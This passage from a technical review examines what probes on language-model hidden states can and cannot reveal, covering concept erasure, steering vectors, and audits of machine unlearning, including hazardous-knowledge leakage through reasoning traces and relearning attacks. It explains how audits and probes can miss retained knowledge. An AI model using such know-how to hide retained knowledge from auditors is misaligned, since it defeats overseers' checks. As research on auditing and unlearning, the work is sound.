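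An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits about its syntax tree on average. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, at layer 7. A more restricted probe, which used one matrix where an attention head uses two, extracted only 23 bits from BERT. An auditor who used the restricted probe would have underestimated how much the next layer's attention could extract.

Pimentel and colleagues stress that the figure shows what a head could extract, and BERT's own trained heads did not produce attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees. A null result from such a probe would show only a limit on what one head could compute in its attention weights. V would still lack the functions that many heads and MLPs compute in sequence, so the missing premise would remain unmet.

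### Reading several layers, or knowing something else

Reading two layers together gives no more Shannon information than reading the earlier one alone, but it can give more V-information. Suppose one layer holds the two coins and the next holds only the hidden unit h. Linear probes gain 0 bits about whether the coins differ from the first layer alone and 0.31 bits from h alone, but they gain the full bit from both layers together. An audit that takes the highest value at any single layer would report 0.31 bits. Transformers can combine layers in this way because each layer adds its result to the hidden state.

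Hewitt and colleagues developed a method, conditional probing, that can measure this difference. They train one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B joined to the hidden state X, and subtract their gains. The result estimates

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

One study of ELMo, a language model older than BERT, used a word's input vector as the baseline and linear probes as V. Its figures imply that probes extract 0.06 bits more about the word's grammatical relation from the input vector and the model's last layer together than from the last layer alone. For coarse parts of speech, the difference is 0.04 bits. Both differences are small but exceed a tolerance of 0.01 bits.

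A reader may also know something that is not in the hidden states. Someone who already knows x₁ can tell from x₂ whether the coins differ, by using one linear probe when x₁ = 0 and the opposite probe when x₁ = 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studies this problem for medical images, where a hospital wants to share vectors that reveal whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube.

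The paper proves that two kinds of linear null conflict here. Suppose linear probes can't read the tube from the vectors within either diagnosis group. Patients with and without a tube then have the same mean vector in each group, m₁ for those with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the rest. Over all patients, the difference between the mean with a tube and the mean without one is

β(m₁ − m₀),

where β is how much more common a collapsed lung is among patients with a tube. A linear null over all patients requires this difference to be zero. If the tube and the diagnosis are associated, β is not zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and linear probes can no longer read the diagnosis either. An eraser that produces an overall null and keeps the diagnosis linearly readable must therefore leave the tube linearly readable within at least one diagnosis group.

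In experiments on photographs of faces, after *LEACE* had erased an attribute overall, some information about it remained readable within groups in all four image models tested, across 85 pairs of attributes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore also checks its own erasures with a separate linear probe within each class of the main task and a nonlinear probe trained on the edited states. Because nonlinear leakage remained, the paper presents its results as improvements at a fixed level of linear leakage, not as guarantees that the concept is gone.

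## What probing has measured across layers

In theory, a layer can make a target easier to read, but the theory does not predict how often this happens in real networks. Researchers have compared layers in ordinary trained networks, in networks where they had erased a property at an intermediate layer, and in language models after unlearning. Few designed their experiments to test what a null result at one layer implies for later layers, so the evidence on that question is often indirect.

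### Ordinary trained networks

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of two language models and measured V-information in bits. The older model, ELMo, gives each word a fixed vector and then passes the sentence through two recurrent layers that read it in both directions. Some probes predicted a word's part of speech (from 17 coarse tags or a finer set), its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, or whether it belongs to a name. Others predicted whether a whole sentence was positive or negative.

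The table gives two measures for each layer. The "gain" is the layer's V-information minus the word vector's. The "conditional gain", from conditional probing, is the V-information the layer adds when the probe also receives the word vector.

| Property | Gain, layer 1 | Gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
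| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Linear probes extract 0.99 bits more about grammatical relations from the first layer than from the word vector. Some of this large gain must be Shannon information from other positions in the sentence rather than re-encoding, because a word's hidden state also draws on those positions. For example, "dog" is the subject of "the dog barked" and the object of "I saw the dog", and even an unrestricted probe couldn't tell which from the vector for "dog" alone. To isolate the re-encoding, the baseline probe would need the word vectors of the whole sentence.

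The sentiment result comes closer to that comparison because its probes take as input the average of the vectors for all the words in the sentence, so both sides draw on the same words. But an average of word vectors ignores word order, which the first layer can use, so the 0.18 bits may reflect word order as well as re-encoding.

From the first layer to the second, V-information falls for every property. For coarse parts of speech, it falls by 0.04 bits, or by 0.02 if the probe also has the word vector, so part of the loss is information the word vector already offered. The same pattern extends over more layers in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its word vectors. Conditional probing shows that its later layers lose only the part-of-speech information already available from the word vector. The scores come from development data, and the smallest differences may be noise.

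Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, studied prompts that contain the answer to a question, often one that conflicts with what the model learned in training. They read each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate hidden state. In Llama and other models, their measure of V-information about the prompt's answer rose over a range of layers and then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models it was generally higher at intermediate layers than at the last one. In their illustration, the prompt supports the answer "Google", which was the most probable answer at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

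However, the logit lens is a single fixed predictor for each layer, so its log loss gives only a lower bound on what linear probes could read. The curve could rise even if linear probes could read the answer equally well at every layer, because early layers may encode it in directions that the output matrix does not use. A change of encoding could also explain the later fall.

Whatever its cause, the fall affected the answers. When Yuan and colleagues took the output from the best intermediate layer of Llama 2 7B, the model's score rose from 54.3 to 70.8. The score rose from 42.5 to 66.5 on questions where the prompt contradicted the model's own knowledge, but fell from 90.9 to 86.9 where the two matched. This pattern would make sense if the last layers favour remembered answers over those in the prompt, though the experiment doesn't show which layers supply the remembered answers.

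### Erasing a property at one layer

Studying what follows a null result requires finding a layer with a null or creating one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, created nulls in BERT using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions the classifier used from the hidden states, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a classifier scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited states and trained fresh probes on each layer's output.

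When coarse parts of speech were erased at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy, scoring only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below probes on the same layers of the unedited network. Probes on those unedited layers all scored above 80%, so the recovered accuracy was at least about 67%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. Erasure in the second half of the network left larger drops, of 16.6 to 46.4 points.

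This result from a real network is close to the coin example. Almost no part-of-speech information was recoverable with linear classifiers at one layer, but a great deal was recoverable with linear probes a few layers later. The later layers probably recomputed the part of speech from the word's identity, which can survive the erasure.

Another result in the paper supports this explanation. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT's last hidden state, then used the output matrix to predict the word at each position, with that word visible in the input. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so looking up the predicted word would probably give the right tag for more than half the words. A linear classifier predicting part of speech from the same hidden states scored barely above 32%. As in the four-label example, choosing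 the highest score recovers information that linear probes cannot.

The recovery result calls for caution because the erasure was probably incomplete. The stopping rule was based on accuracy, and a classifier can be no more accurate than a constant guess while its probabilities still carry information. *LEACE* repeated part of the experiment with 18 tags and found that classifiers still beat the constant guess after 20 rounds of this erasure. Attention could then pool the small amounts of information left at many positions.

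Elazar and colleagues also did not edit the vectors for BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text. Later layers could have drawn on these few vectors, but that would explain the whole recovery only if the vectors encoded the tags of all the words in a sentence.

The trend also reverses when BERT predicts a word masked in the input. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, and recovery was better after erasure in the upper layers. This fits the explanation above, because a masked position has no word identity from which later layers could recover the erased information, but those layers could still have used the neighbouring words. Elazar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

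The paper also states that a model cannot use a property if a probe predicts it only at chance. Its recovery results are evidence against this, at least for linear probes, because if later layers can restore a property to a readable form, they can also use it.

A probe's success in reading a property from a layer also doesn't show that the model uses it. Linear probes on BERT's last layer detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for a constant guess. Yet erasing this property barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property harmed word prediction.

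### Exact erasure at every layer

Iterative projection also removes far more than the property. In the repetition by *LEACE*, 20 rounds removed 360 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. The paper's own eraser, also called LEACE, removed 17. Among the affine maps that make the label means equal, and so defeat linear probes, it is the one with the smallest average squared change to the states:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

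Here μ is the average hidden state. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects the rescaled states onto the directions correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (y + n, n), where the label y is −1 or 1 and n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean state is (−1, 0) when y = −1 and (1, 0) when y = 1. Setting the first coordinate to 0 would make these means equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the second coordinate to separate the noise from the label and maps the state to (n, n), which also makes the means equal but has an average squared change of only 1.

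With this smaller edit, erasing parts of speech from a single layer of BERT affected word prediction only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11, whereas iterative projection had its largest effect at layer 6. This suggests that much of the damage from iterative projection came from the other dimensions it removed. The smaller edit might have had only a mild effect in early layers because later layers restored the tags, as in the recovery experiment, or because word prediction did not need them at that point.

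Concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer erasure described earlier, prevents such restoration for linear probes. It fits each eraser with the earlier ones already applied, because an edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later layers. An eraser fitted to the unedited network may therefore fail to make the mean hidden state the same for every label.

The paper describes removing part-of-speech information from Llama and Pythia models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and the same number to measure the effect. The table gives the log loss for predicting text, in bits per byte. The random control removes the same number of directions, chosen without regard to part of speech. SAL is an earlier eraser that also makes the mean representation the same for every label, but it changes the representations more. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only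 token frequencies.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| Llama 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The models evidently rely on linearly readable parts of speech, or on features closely tied to them. But the two erasers both remove this linearly readable information while worsening text prediction by very different amounts, so the drop in performance doesn't directly measure how much a model needs the property. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would.

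The paper reports only how much the erasures worsened the model's final predictions. The most useful measurement for an auditor would have been how readable the tags had become again just before each new erasure, since that would show how much V-information each layer restores after an exact linear null.

### A vector that works although decoders fail

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) may provide a counterexample to probing as a whole. It reports cases in which a model acts on a function vector although no decoder can find the answer. To make a function vector, Nadaf averaged a model's hidden states on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding the result to the hidden state of a new prompt often makes the model perform the task.

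Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 72 cases. Steering counted as successful if the model got more than 10% of the answers right. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, it ranked the answer's first token among its top ten for more than 10% of inputs. In 10 of the 72 cases, steering succeeded but the logit lens failed.

Nadaf then tried stronger decoders on these ten cases. A version of the logit lens that first rescales and shifts each coordinate succeeded in one. A probe with two layers succeeded in five, including that one. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, for instance, it found the first letter of a word for 91% of inputs, compared with 8% for the logit lens. To count as a success, the probe also had to beat a control by at least 5 percentage points. The control was an identical probe trained on randomly reassigned answers.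 These five cases remained:

| Model | Task | Logit lens | Two-layer probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | First letter | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Colour of an object | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | Colour of an object | 6% | 88% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | Colour of an object | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | Synonym | 9% | 5% | 4% |

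All these decoders read runs without the function vector, so they show that the answer was hard to find in the unsteered model. The model could still compute it once the vector is added. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to the steered runs, two of the five cases became readable. The lens's success rate rose from about 1% to 92% for colours in Mistral, and by 61 percentage points for synonyms.

The three null results for colour are also uninformative. The answers include only about eight colours, so a list of ten guesses can contain them all. A probe that ignores the object can score close to 90%, which leaves a real probe little room to beat the control. In the base version of Gemma, the logit lens found the colour for 73% of objects, yet the two-layer probe failed the test against its control.

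The two-layer probe was weak on other tasks too. For capitals in the same Gemma model, the logit lens succeeded for 93% of countries and the probe for none. One likely reason is that the probe's output weights were trained from scratch, and the test countries were not in its training data. If a capital never appeared as a training answer, the probe had no examples for learning when to output it. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, which already covers the whole vocabulary.

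In the three Llama and Gemma cases, the logit lens rarely found the answer even after steering. For first letters in Llama, it never succeeded for more than 3.5% of inputs. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so if Nadaf's readings included that layer, the steered model did not usually give the answer as its next token. Steering was scored more leniently. It counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, which was up to three tokens long for first letters and five for colours, and a letter can easily appear inside an unrelated word. At least part of the gap between steering and the logit lens may come from this difference in scoring.

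The study does show that a function vector doesn't have to resemble the answer it leads to. Vectors that steered the model with more than 90% accuracy still gave incoherent lists of tokens when Nadaf passed them through the output matrix. An auditor who looked for answers in such a vector would miss an instruction that later layers turn into an answer.

### Hidden states after unlearning

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their generative probes on TOFU, on news articles from the MUSE-News benchmark, and on hazardous biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. For almost every unlearning method on TOFU, probes on some hidden layers produced more correct answers than the model itself. On MUSE-News, probes recovered verbatim text after negative preference optimisation (NPO), as in the earlier example, and after the other methods.

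Most of the evidence on unlearning suggests that hidden states reveal more than outputs, which is good reason to distrust clean output. But an auditor who stops at layer 12 is concerned that a fact probes can't read there might still reach the output, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether that can happen.

The method partly determines the direction of the result. Each generative probe starts as a copy of the model's output matrix, so at the last layer a well-trained probe should do at least as well as the model's own output. The leakage at earlier layers is more informative, because the remaining layers could have carried the answer through to the output but did not.

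Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a theorem about this gap. Let S be the answer, C the question and any text generated so far, R the last hidden state and Z the next token. Suppose the hidden state carries a signal μ about the answer along one direction, with added normal noise of variance τ². Let ε measure how far a unit shift along that direction is from adding the same constant to every logit. Then, in nats,

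I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

where N(μ) is the entropy power of the signal, a measure of its spread. If ε = 0, the token reveals nothing, however much the hidden state contains. But the first line measures what the token adds for someone who already knows the question, and the second does not. In a fixed model, the question and the text so far determine the hidden state, so for that person the hidden state adds nothing about the answer either. The theorem describes how an output matrix can ignore a signal, but it doesn't compare the two leaks on equal terms.

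The experiments also lack a baseline from a model that was not trained on the forget set. The only reference model, "Original", was trained on all the data. TOFU's forget set covers only 20 authors, so unless the train-test split keeps authors apart, a probe has usually trained on other facts about the author in a test question. It could learn an author's nationality from one question-answer pair and use it to guess the birthplace in another. Training the same probes on a model that was not trained on these authors would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

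### Linear and generative probes on the same method

Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) pushes hidden states away from their original values on the forget set and tries to preserve them elsewhere. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, it cut accuracy to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Two other methods, NPO and SimNPO, left accuracy at 42.5% and 41.6%. In the earlier WMDP paper, linear probes had also recovered little from the hidden layers of RMU-trained models.

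Reisizadeh and colleagues used generative probes and free-form answers, and found that RMU leaked substantially more than those two methods. They conclude that linear probes can miss remaining knowledge, but their own probe is also linear. Their experiment also differs from the earlier linear-probe experiment, whose result they quote but did not repeat on their own models, in what the probes had to predict, how they were trained and how the answers were scored. A multiple-choice probe ranks a few options at one position, whereas a generative probe is trained on every token of an answer, and each token it generates goes back through the network.

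The comparison shows that a null result for one target may not hold for another. A probe may fail to tell which of four letters is correct even if another probe can produce part of the answer in words. An auditor therefore has to name both the target and the family of probes when making a claim.

### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues used their probes to build a new unlearning method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). It alternates between two aims: the probes learn to predict the forget set from the hidden states, and the model learns to make those predictions worse. With θ for the model's weights and φ* for the best probes against the current model, the objective is to minimise

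L_forget(θ) + α L_retain(θ) − (β/k) L_probe(θ, φ*).

The first term comes from NPO and suppresses the unwanted output, while the second preserves performance on other data. L_probe is the total log loss of the probes on k chosen layers. It is subtracted because a high loss means the probes recover little. The weights α and β balance the terms. The chosen layers are 8, 10, 12 and 14 for TOFU and 24, 26, 28 and 30 for MUSE-News.

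For the earlier question about a stag party, a probe recovered the right year from the NPO model but produced a phrase about Silicon Valley from the PARS model. The wider results are less clear-cut. Lower scores mean less leakage, and "64 samples" measures how much of the forgotten content reappears if someone asks the same question 64 times with random sampling.

| Test | Original | NPO | PARS |
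|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, one answer | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim text | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MUSE-News, 64 samples | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim text after brief retraining | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |

PARS uses the NPO loss, so the difference between the last two columns is largely due to the probe term. That term helped most against retraining, in which an attacker trains the unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Suppressing the information the probes could extract evidently made the text harder to restore. With 64 samples, though, most of the leakage remained. On TOFU the score fell from 84.3 to 73.7, a reduction of about 13%, although the paper's introduction gives 82.7%.

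Some of the remaining score may be luck, since a model that has never seen an article can still guess the right year or a common name in 64 attempts. There is no such model for comparison, so it is unclear how far 73.7 or 80.6 is above the score of a model that lacks the knowledge.

### Membership in the forget set

Goel and colleagues include a model retrained without the forget set, but their probes predict whether an example belongs to that set, not its correct answer. They use "residual knowledge" to mean the membership information that the original and unlearned models share. To estimate it, they train one probe on each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is the entropy of the membership label minus the lowest average loss that such a pair can reach.

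For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, they report these values:

| Method | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, and gradient difference does the same while also lowering the loss on the data to be kept. The methods rank in the same order for a Gemma and a Qwen model. The near-zero value for the retrained model is an important control because it suggests that the probes aren't just recognising the wording of the questions.

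It doesn't establish what they do recognise. A model that has learned to answer certain questions wrongly may process those questions differently from others, and a probe could detect that difference even if the facts were gone. The retrained model never went through unlearning, so it can't have such traces. Residual membership information is therefore good evidence that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but weaker evidence that it still holds the facts.

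The measure has some practical value. Across models and unlearning methods, it correlated with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten knowledge, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership test based on the model's output probabilities.

RMU's results are a reason not to rely on linear membership probes alone. RMU had the lowest residual knowledge of the five unlearning methods when measured with these probes, but it leaked the most under repeated sampling in the TOFU tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, scoring 96.7 over 64 samples compared with 84.3 for the original model. Those tests used a smaller Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

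## Generated text as further computation

A 32-layer model may write a fact a few sentences into its answer even if reliable probes on every layer detected nothing about that fact while the model processed the question. The model runs all 32 layers again for every token it writes, and each run can use the text that earlier runs produced.

### One pass for every token

After choosing a token, the model appends it to the text and computes a new column of hidden states for it, from layer 1 to layer 32. A text of n tokens takes n passes, and attention makes each result the model writes an input to every later pass. Suppose a network could compute one exclusive-or per layer. Given up to 33 coins, it could work out in a single pass through 32 layers whether an odd number of them show 1. If it wrote down each intermediate result, it could handle as many coins as fit into its context.

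Let C be the prompt, and let g_n be the function that turns it into n tokens when the model always picks the most probable one. For a family W of readers of the text, the composition identity gives

I_W(g_n(C) → Y) = I_{W∘g_n}(C → Y).

Even if the reader W only searches the text for one name, W∘g_n contains n passes of the whole network, with an argmax after each. An auditor's family might contain layers 13 to 32 followed by any affine map. This family covers the rest of the first pass but need not contain anything equivalent to a second. In a fixed model, the text can't carry more Shannon information about Y than the prompt does, but a simple reader may extract far more from the text than from the prompt.

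The auditor also assumed that everything after layer 12 is a function of the hidden states at layer 12. This holds only within one forward pass. A new token starts at layer 1, and its attention in the first 12 layers reads the question's hidden states from before layer 12. Information that the network had discarded by layer 12 can therefore still reach the text through an earlier layer. If the hidden states at layer 12 determine the prompt, as they almost always do in standard transformers, an unrestricted reader could reconstruct those earlier states, but a linear probe generally could not.

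### A removed fact that follows from two others

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a fact that follows from two others. In a simplified version, a model has learned three facts about an invented family: Camila's husband is Xavier, Xavier's child is Wyatt, and Camila's child is Wyatt. Suppose the makers of the training text tossed a fair coin to name the child Wyatt or Nora, and let Y be the result. An unlearning method then deletes the fact about Camila's child and leaves the other two.

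Suppose also that the model can look up only one stored fact per pass, and that nothing else in its weights depends on the coin. When someone asks who Camila's child is, the lookup fails, and the model writes about her husband instead. The table shows the pass that starts each new piece of text.

| End of the text so far | Stored fact the pass uses | What the model writes next | Shannon information about Y in the new hidden states |
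|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is Camila's child?" | none | "Camila's husband is" | 0 bits |
| "Camila's husband is" | Camila's husband | "Xavier. Xavier's child is" | 0 bits |
| "Xavier's child is" | Xavier's child | "Wyatt." | 1 bit |

While the model is processing the question, even an unrestricted probe gets 0 bits about Y from every layer, because the forward pass never uses the stored fact that depends on the coin. After the model has written two steps, anyone can get the full bit by checking which of the two names appears. The weights supply the information, as in the birthplace example, so the data-processing inequality still holds. In that example, the auditor could find the fact by running the remaining layers on the question, but here the model uses the fact only after it has written "Xavier".

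Real models can behave like this one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking them questions that required combining two of those facts. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They answered the combined questions well if they could write out the steps, but only at chance level if they had to answer immediately.

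Newer models can sometimes combine facts without writing out any reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions right. The questions used real facts, so a model might have seen a question's subject and its answer together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions where that may have happened. If a model combines the facts in one pass, probes at the question may find the deduced answer, but if it can't, they may find nothing even though the model's text will later state the answer.

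### Forgotten content in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before their final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan et al., 2025) applied RMU to two such models and tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Another language model judged each trace and counted it as leaking if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one.

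The paper also introduces R²MU, which extends RMU by pushing the hidden states on reasoning traces towards a random vector. To preserve reasoning ability, it keeps the hidden states on mathematical reasoning close to their original values.

| Model | Unlearning method | Traces that leak | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | none | 72.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 8B | RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% |
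| Llama 8B | R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen 14B | none | 86.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 14B | RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen 14B | R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% |

After RMU, the models answered 31% of the questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, yet a fifth to a third of the traces leaked. An audit of the answers alone would have missed these leaks. The averages don't show how often a leaking trace came before a wrong answer, since the leaks could be concentrated among the questions that the models got right. The judge's categories are also broad, so a trace may count as a leak when the model only rules out a wrong option using general biology that nobody tried to remove.

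A low leakage rate can also mean that the model has stopped writing usable text. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on R-TOFU, a version of the TOFU benchmark with reasoning traces. On 95% to 100% of the questions about forgotten authors, the model produced incoherent text and usually never reached an answer. Such a trace gives little evidence of what the weights hold. Four older methods left the text more readable but removed little. On the largest forget set, 77% to 90% of their final answers still contained forgotten content.

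Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, leaves the weights unchanged. A classifier checks each sentence of the trace, and at the first leak the system discards the rest and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. No final answer leaked, and the traces were almost clean. But on the largest forget set, the classifier had found a leak in the initial trace for all 400 questions. REDaCT therefore suppresses the facts in the visible text, while the weights still hold all of them.

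An auditor usually has to infer from the text what the weights hold. If the reasoning trace leaks more than the answer, for example, evaluators may conclude that the weights hold knowledge the answer hides. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examine this inference in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They trained a model on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then applied NPO to the final answers only. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the unlearned model completed it in 83% of traces and 60% of answers.

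They then kept the weights fixed and replaced the trace. The model completed the phrase in 37% of answers when the replacement was a short neutral sentence, and in 20% when the trace was empty. The model's own trace therefore helped it produce the phrase. In a second training run with a different random seed, the same replacements raised the rate to between 98% and 100%, so that model completed the phrase more often without its own trace.

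Li and colleagues conclude that a gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. The phrases were invented, though, and the prompt contained only their beginnings, so the rest almost certainly came from the weights wherever it appeared. The gap can't show whether the trace gives access to anything that the answer alone could not. Formatting can also distort the measurement. In a Llama model, the marker that ends the trace was often missing, so the scoring program treated the trace as empty and reported leakage in 8% of traces, although all the answers contained the phrase.

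In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) studied a task closer to the example of Camila's family. They described a person without naming them, and the model had to choose another fact about that person. They used three methods to make the reasoning model Qwen3 8B forget Elon Musk, then tested it on questions about Musk that it had previously answered correctly. It still got 58% to 69% right and wrote the forgotten name in 90% to 94% of its traces. For other well-known people, the name appeared in more than 74% of traces.

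In a test of whether writing the name helped, Qwen3 was told not to mention it while reasoning about 50 questions the model had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. This suggests that the written name served as an intermediate result, but some of the drop could come from ordinary variation, since only correctly answered questions were selected and no second run without the instruction was reported.

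The unlearning was also uneven across methods. On direct questions about Musk, a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.31 to 0.11 with NPO, but only to 0.27 and 0.28 with the other two methods. For those two, the traces may contain facts that the model could also have given directly.

### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues introduced the term deep unlearning for removing a fact so that nobody can deduce it from what the model retains. Let K be the set of facts in the model and R a set of rules, such as "a husband's child is also his wife's child". The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A method that removes a set of facts U deeply unlearns the fact k if

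k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

In Camila's family, deleting only the fact that her child is Wyatt doesn't meet this condition, but deleting it together with either of the two supporting facts does. Each of these pairs is a minimal set, because deleting only part of it would leave the fact deducible.

The paper defines a method's recall as the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. A method that blocks every deduction of a target must have removed all of some minimal set, so a recall below 1 means that at least one deduction of the target still works.

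Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family relationships one at a time with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent could remove a target alone with little other damage. Removing the facts that supported it was harder, partly because some targets required the removal of more than ten facts. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best average recall with accuracy of at least 0.8 was 0.75, and the best average accuracy with recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77.

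Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran a similar test on two newer and larger models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model, they chose 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books and searched for paths, which are sets of other facts that together imply a target. They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they found, and the targets with a smaller selection of those facts, chosen to break every path found with the least estimated damage to other knowledge.

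A path scores 1 if the model gives a wrong answer about at least one of the path's facts. Otherwise, the score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The table gives the average path score after unlearning with NPO and the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts to forget | Path score, Qwen | Nearby facts, Qwen | Path score, Gemma | Nearby facts, Gemma |
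|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all support found | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and selected support | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Gemma's perfect path score came from a broken model, whose score on a separate reasoning test fell to zero. Selecting fewer facts avoided this collapse but left more paths usable. Qwen's path score of 0.93 could still leave target facts deducible, because one intact path is enough to deduce a fact. The reference graph contained about 32 paths per target for Qwen, and a target with 32 paths could keep two fully intact and still score 0.94.

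The search for paths also depended on reading hidden states. Adding names decoded from intermediate layers to those in the model's responses raised the number of verified paths by 18% for Qwen and 66% for Gemma. Both papers check the supporting facts with separate questions, so they measure whether the model retains enough to make a deduction possible, not whether it would make that deduction in its own text.

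### Multi-step questions

In other tests, the model must deduce the answer. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) removed single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depend on them, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. In Llama 3.1 8B, NPO with further training on retained facts cut accuracy on the removed facts from 99.2% to 66.8%, but accuracy on the multi-step questions fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

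If the model had answered by first retrieving the removed fact, we would expect it to fail on the multi-step questions about as often as on the direct ones. It probably reached many of its correct answers in another way. It may have stored a direct association between Tesla and the birthplace, or the longer question may have led it to retrieve the removed fact when the direct one didn't.

Later benchmarks vary the kind of inference. *GONE* (2026) builds chains of two and three facts around each target. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares direct questions with questions that use six logical structures. The table shows three of these structures for Llama 3.1 8B. A chain question links facts in sequence, an elimination question rules out alternatives, and a backward question reasons from a false consequence to a false premise. Each figure is the percentage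 of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so a lower figure means more leakage. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
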